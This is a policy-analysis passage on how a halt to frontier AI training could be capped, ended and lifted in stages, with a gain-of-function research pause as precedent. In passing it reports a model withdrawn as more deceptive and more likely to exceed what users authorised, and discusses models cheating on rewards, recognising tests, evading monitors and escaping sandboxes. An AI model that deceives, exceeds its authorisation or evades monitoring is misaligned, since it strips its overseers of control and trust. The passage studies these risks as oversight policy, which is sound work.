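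This argument relies partly on extrapolation and on evidence from a period when people did nearly all the research. During a halt on training, existing models could still search for better methods. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR recently examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. A halt might slow the erosion of the cap, but governments would be unwise to rely on that.

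### Lowering the cap, limiting research or limiting chips

Governments could lower the cap as methods improve. To offset a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years and 1.2 × 10²² after four. The early cuts would mainly affect companies. By the fourth year, the cap would forbid a run that 16 H100s could finish in about three weeks. It would then burden universities and small firms, and inspectors would have far more sites to check. Governments would also have to measure progress in methods to know how much to cut, and developers would have a reason to hide their discoveries.

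Limits on research would address the cause of the erosion, but they would restrict scientific freedom the most and be the hardest to enforce reliably. They would also forbid some methods that would make harmless AI cheaper.

Limits on chips would do little to preserve a cap as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, because breaking it takes so few chips. They would help indirectly by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, and would make a secret frontier-scale training run much harder. The limits would hurt chip makers and everyone who wants more computing power for existing AI. This protection also weakens over time, and in Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues concede that cheating could become easier to hide as training becomes more efficient.

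A sensible combination would be to limit chips from the start, lower the cap for the first few years, and restrict only the research most likely to produce large gains. This would provide more time, but a halt that depends on compute limits would still become harder to maintain each year.

### Who decides that the halt can end

| Condition for ending | Who would judge | Evidence required | Main weakness |
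|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus and public consent | Undecided; perhaps an expert panel and a vote | Broad agreement among scientists; clear public support | A small minority could block it, or a vague question could decide it |
| Safety case | Whoever reviews the developer's argument | Test results, monitoring records and reasons to trust them | Nobody can test a model before training it |
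| Regulator's approval | A public agency | Safety cases and the agency's own tests | The agency may lack expertise or give in to political pressure |
| Fixed date | Nobody | None | The halt ends even if the danger remains |

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes scientific consensus and public consent the conditions for lifting its proposed ban. OpenAI now uses similar language about AI that improves itself without human involvement. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company says that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices". Neither text provides for a vote or names a body to organise one. Governments could ask an international panel of scientists to report on specific questions, such as whether developers can reliably detect deception by AI systems, and then leave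 the decision to parliaments. Scientists could agree on such questions more easily than on whether superintelligence is safe, and voters would still decide, through their representatives, how much risk to accept.

### Safety cases before training

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety-critical industries have traditionally used safety cases to justify deploying a system. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed working towards safety cases for an earlier stage, the reinforcement learning of frontier models.

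The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a proposal under which developers would avoid rewarding models for cheating, contain them in secure sandboxes, and monitor them with a system that can pause a run automatically. Developers would also keep records that agents cannot alter, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

A safety case for a training run might claim that no agent will reach computers outside the laboratory. The developer would argue that the sandbox will hold, and that the monitor will stop the run if the sandbox fails. It could test this by having other models try to break out. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. It would need 3,000 failed attempts to support a rate below one in 1,000, and three million for one in a million.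 Even then, the result would apply only to attackers like those in the test, and a stronger model might find a method that none of them tried.

The September guidelines did not cover the use of a finished model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but no outsider has to agree to them. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz was unsure that the September plan would be enough, but thought that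 carrying it out fully would be a vast improvement.

Developers would also need to know when a new safety case is due. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 22 November OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki called for developers to agree on measures of progress, and on how much monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggested basing the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

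Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a legal threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. Comparison is hard partly because models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, a perplexity of 4.5 for the first is equivalent to about 2.7 for the second. A regulator could correct this by measuring prediction per character on a secret text. Correcting for reasoning would be harder, and the regulator would need other tests for the skills that reasoning improves.

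### A regulator's approval or a fixed date

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether a public agency should have the final say. The five principles that Amodei proposed on 30 November include mandatory tests by an agency or by testers it licenses. Authorities could block a model's training, internal use or release, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI's earlier 2026 policy blueprint would have the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. OpenAI's later proposal for international standards would not automatically require anyone's approval either, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*.

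OpenAI's position protects developers from a slow or politically motivated agency. But it is poorly suited to ending a halt, because an evaluator that can only make recommendations cannot keep the halt in force if a developer rejects them. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create their own standards body by early 2027. That body could supply expertise, but its founders would profit from resuming development.

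In its latest delay, Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it will wait longer if its safety work falls short. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can audit the delay, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The article accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The objection is a fair criticism of the delay as a model for an agreed halt, but less fair as a criticism of the decision to delay.

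If a halt ends on a fixed date, no one has to judge when to end it, and people who fear it would never end are reassured. Developers also know exactly when to have their chips and staff ready. In an international halt, what happens by default if the parties disagree matters more than the date. If the United States and China must both agree to extend the halt, either can end it by refusing, whereas requiring both to agree to end it lets either prolong it indefinitely. A compromise would be a short automatic extension, during which independent reviewers publish their assessment of the developers' safety cases.

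### Research to finish before resuming

Researchers could use a halt to test whether safety findings from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. Any safety case for a new training run depends on that assumption. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. During a halt, researchers could measure this trend in older models, use it to predict how well monitors would work on the strongest existing models, and then check the predictions. If the predictions were wrong, researchers would have little reason to trust similar ones about models that nobody has trained.

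They could also reproduce the incidents of 2026 in sealed environments and find out which changes in training prevent them. They could train small models with hidden flaws and test whether independent auditors can find the flaws without being told what to look for. These experiments would fit under most proposed caps, and because each could clearly fail, a success would be good evidence.

Good results on one model do not guarantee good results on the next. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. Developers would therefore need a new safety case for each substantially stronger model.

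### Lifting a halt in stages

Governments could limit the jump in capability when a halt ends by raising the compute cap gradually. Suppose a halt has lasted three years, the largest run before the halt used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and methods have become three times as efficient each year. A run of about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would now produce a model about as capable as that earlier run did. Governments could raise the cap to that level fairly quickly, because the world would already have models of roughly that capability. If they removed the cap, a developer could repeat the old run with the new methods, which would be equivalent to using 27 times as much compute with the old ones.

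Starting from 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, governments might raise the cap by a factor of 1.73 every six months. If methods also kept improving by that factor every six months, the effective compute of the largest run would triple with each step and grow ninefold a year. The cap would return to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP after six steps, or three years. Before the halt, effective compute would have grown about twelvefold a year if compute budgets grew by a factor of 4.1, the rate that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites, and efficiency tripled. The steps would therefore prevent a jump but make growth only slightly slower than before the halt. Governments that wanted more caution would need smaller steps or longer intervals.

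At each stage, one or two developers could train a model under inspection before others were allowed to follow. Amodei's proposed waiting period would fit here. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and an agency could extend the wait. If tests went badly, the cap would return to its previous level. Developers would also have to keep the new weights secret until the tests were complete.

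OpenAI resumed work in a similar order after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's August 2026 account says it moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest run on hold while it used smaller ones to check its safeguards. That took one company weeks, and rival governments would need much longer because they would have to agree on the results before each step.

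### The pause on virus research

The US government paused funding for some virus research from 2014 to 2017. The pause had a written condition for ending, and the government met it, but the dispute still returned.

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it. In January 2012, 39 researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. In 2014, government laboratories reported several accidents, including shipments of live anthrax. That October, the White House paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread through the air among mammals. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, explains that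 the pause was to last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" had produced a new policy.

Officials wanted to compare the risks and benefits of such research and work out how to decide which projects to fund. They commissioned a risk-benefit analysis and an ethical review, and the National Academies held two symposia. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended extra review for the most dangerous projects. The health department adopted such a system in December 2017 and ended the pause for its own funding. Reviewers would ask, among other things, whether the virus was a credible source of a future pandemic, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, objected that the last test overlooked how different experiments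 could serve the same values.

The department reviewed only four projects under this system in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was not being reviewed.

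The COVID-19 pandemic made the definition a national controversy. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses, and had decided that neither the pause nor the later review system covered it. NIH says this work could not have produced the pandemic virus, whose origin remains unproven. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, argued over whether NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research. Epstein points out that Paul meant any research that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant only research that required the special review.

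The pause had ended because the government adopted a policy, and no one had to show that the policy worked. The pause in the American superintelligence bill has a similar weakness, since it would end once a new department had enough staff and clear rules. Before ending a halt on AI, governments could test their review system on past training runs to see whether it catches the ones that led to trouble.

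Some virologists also objected that nobody can know what an experiment will produce before doing it. The same is true of training a new AI model. Epstein replies that it makes no sense to finish a project to learn whether it should have been done. A policy issued in May 2024 therefore required review if experts would expect a dangerous result with "non-trivial likelihood". It covered more kinds of research than its predecessor, but still only research with government funding. In May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a replacement policy.
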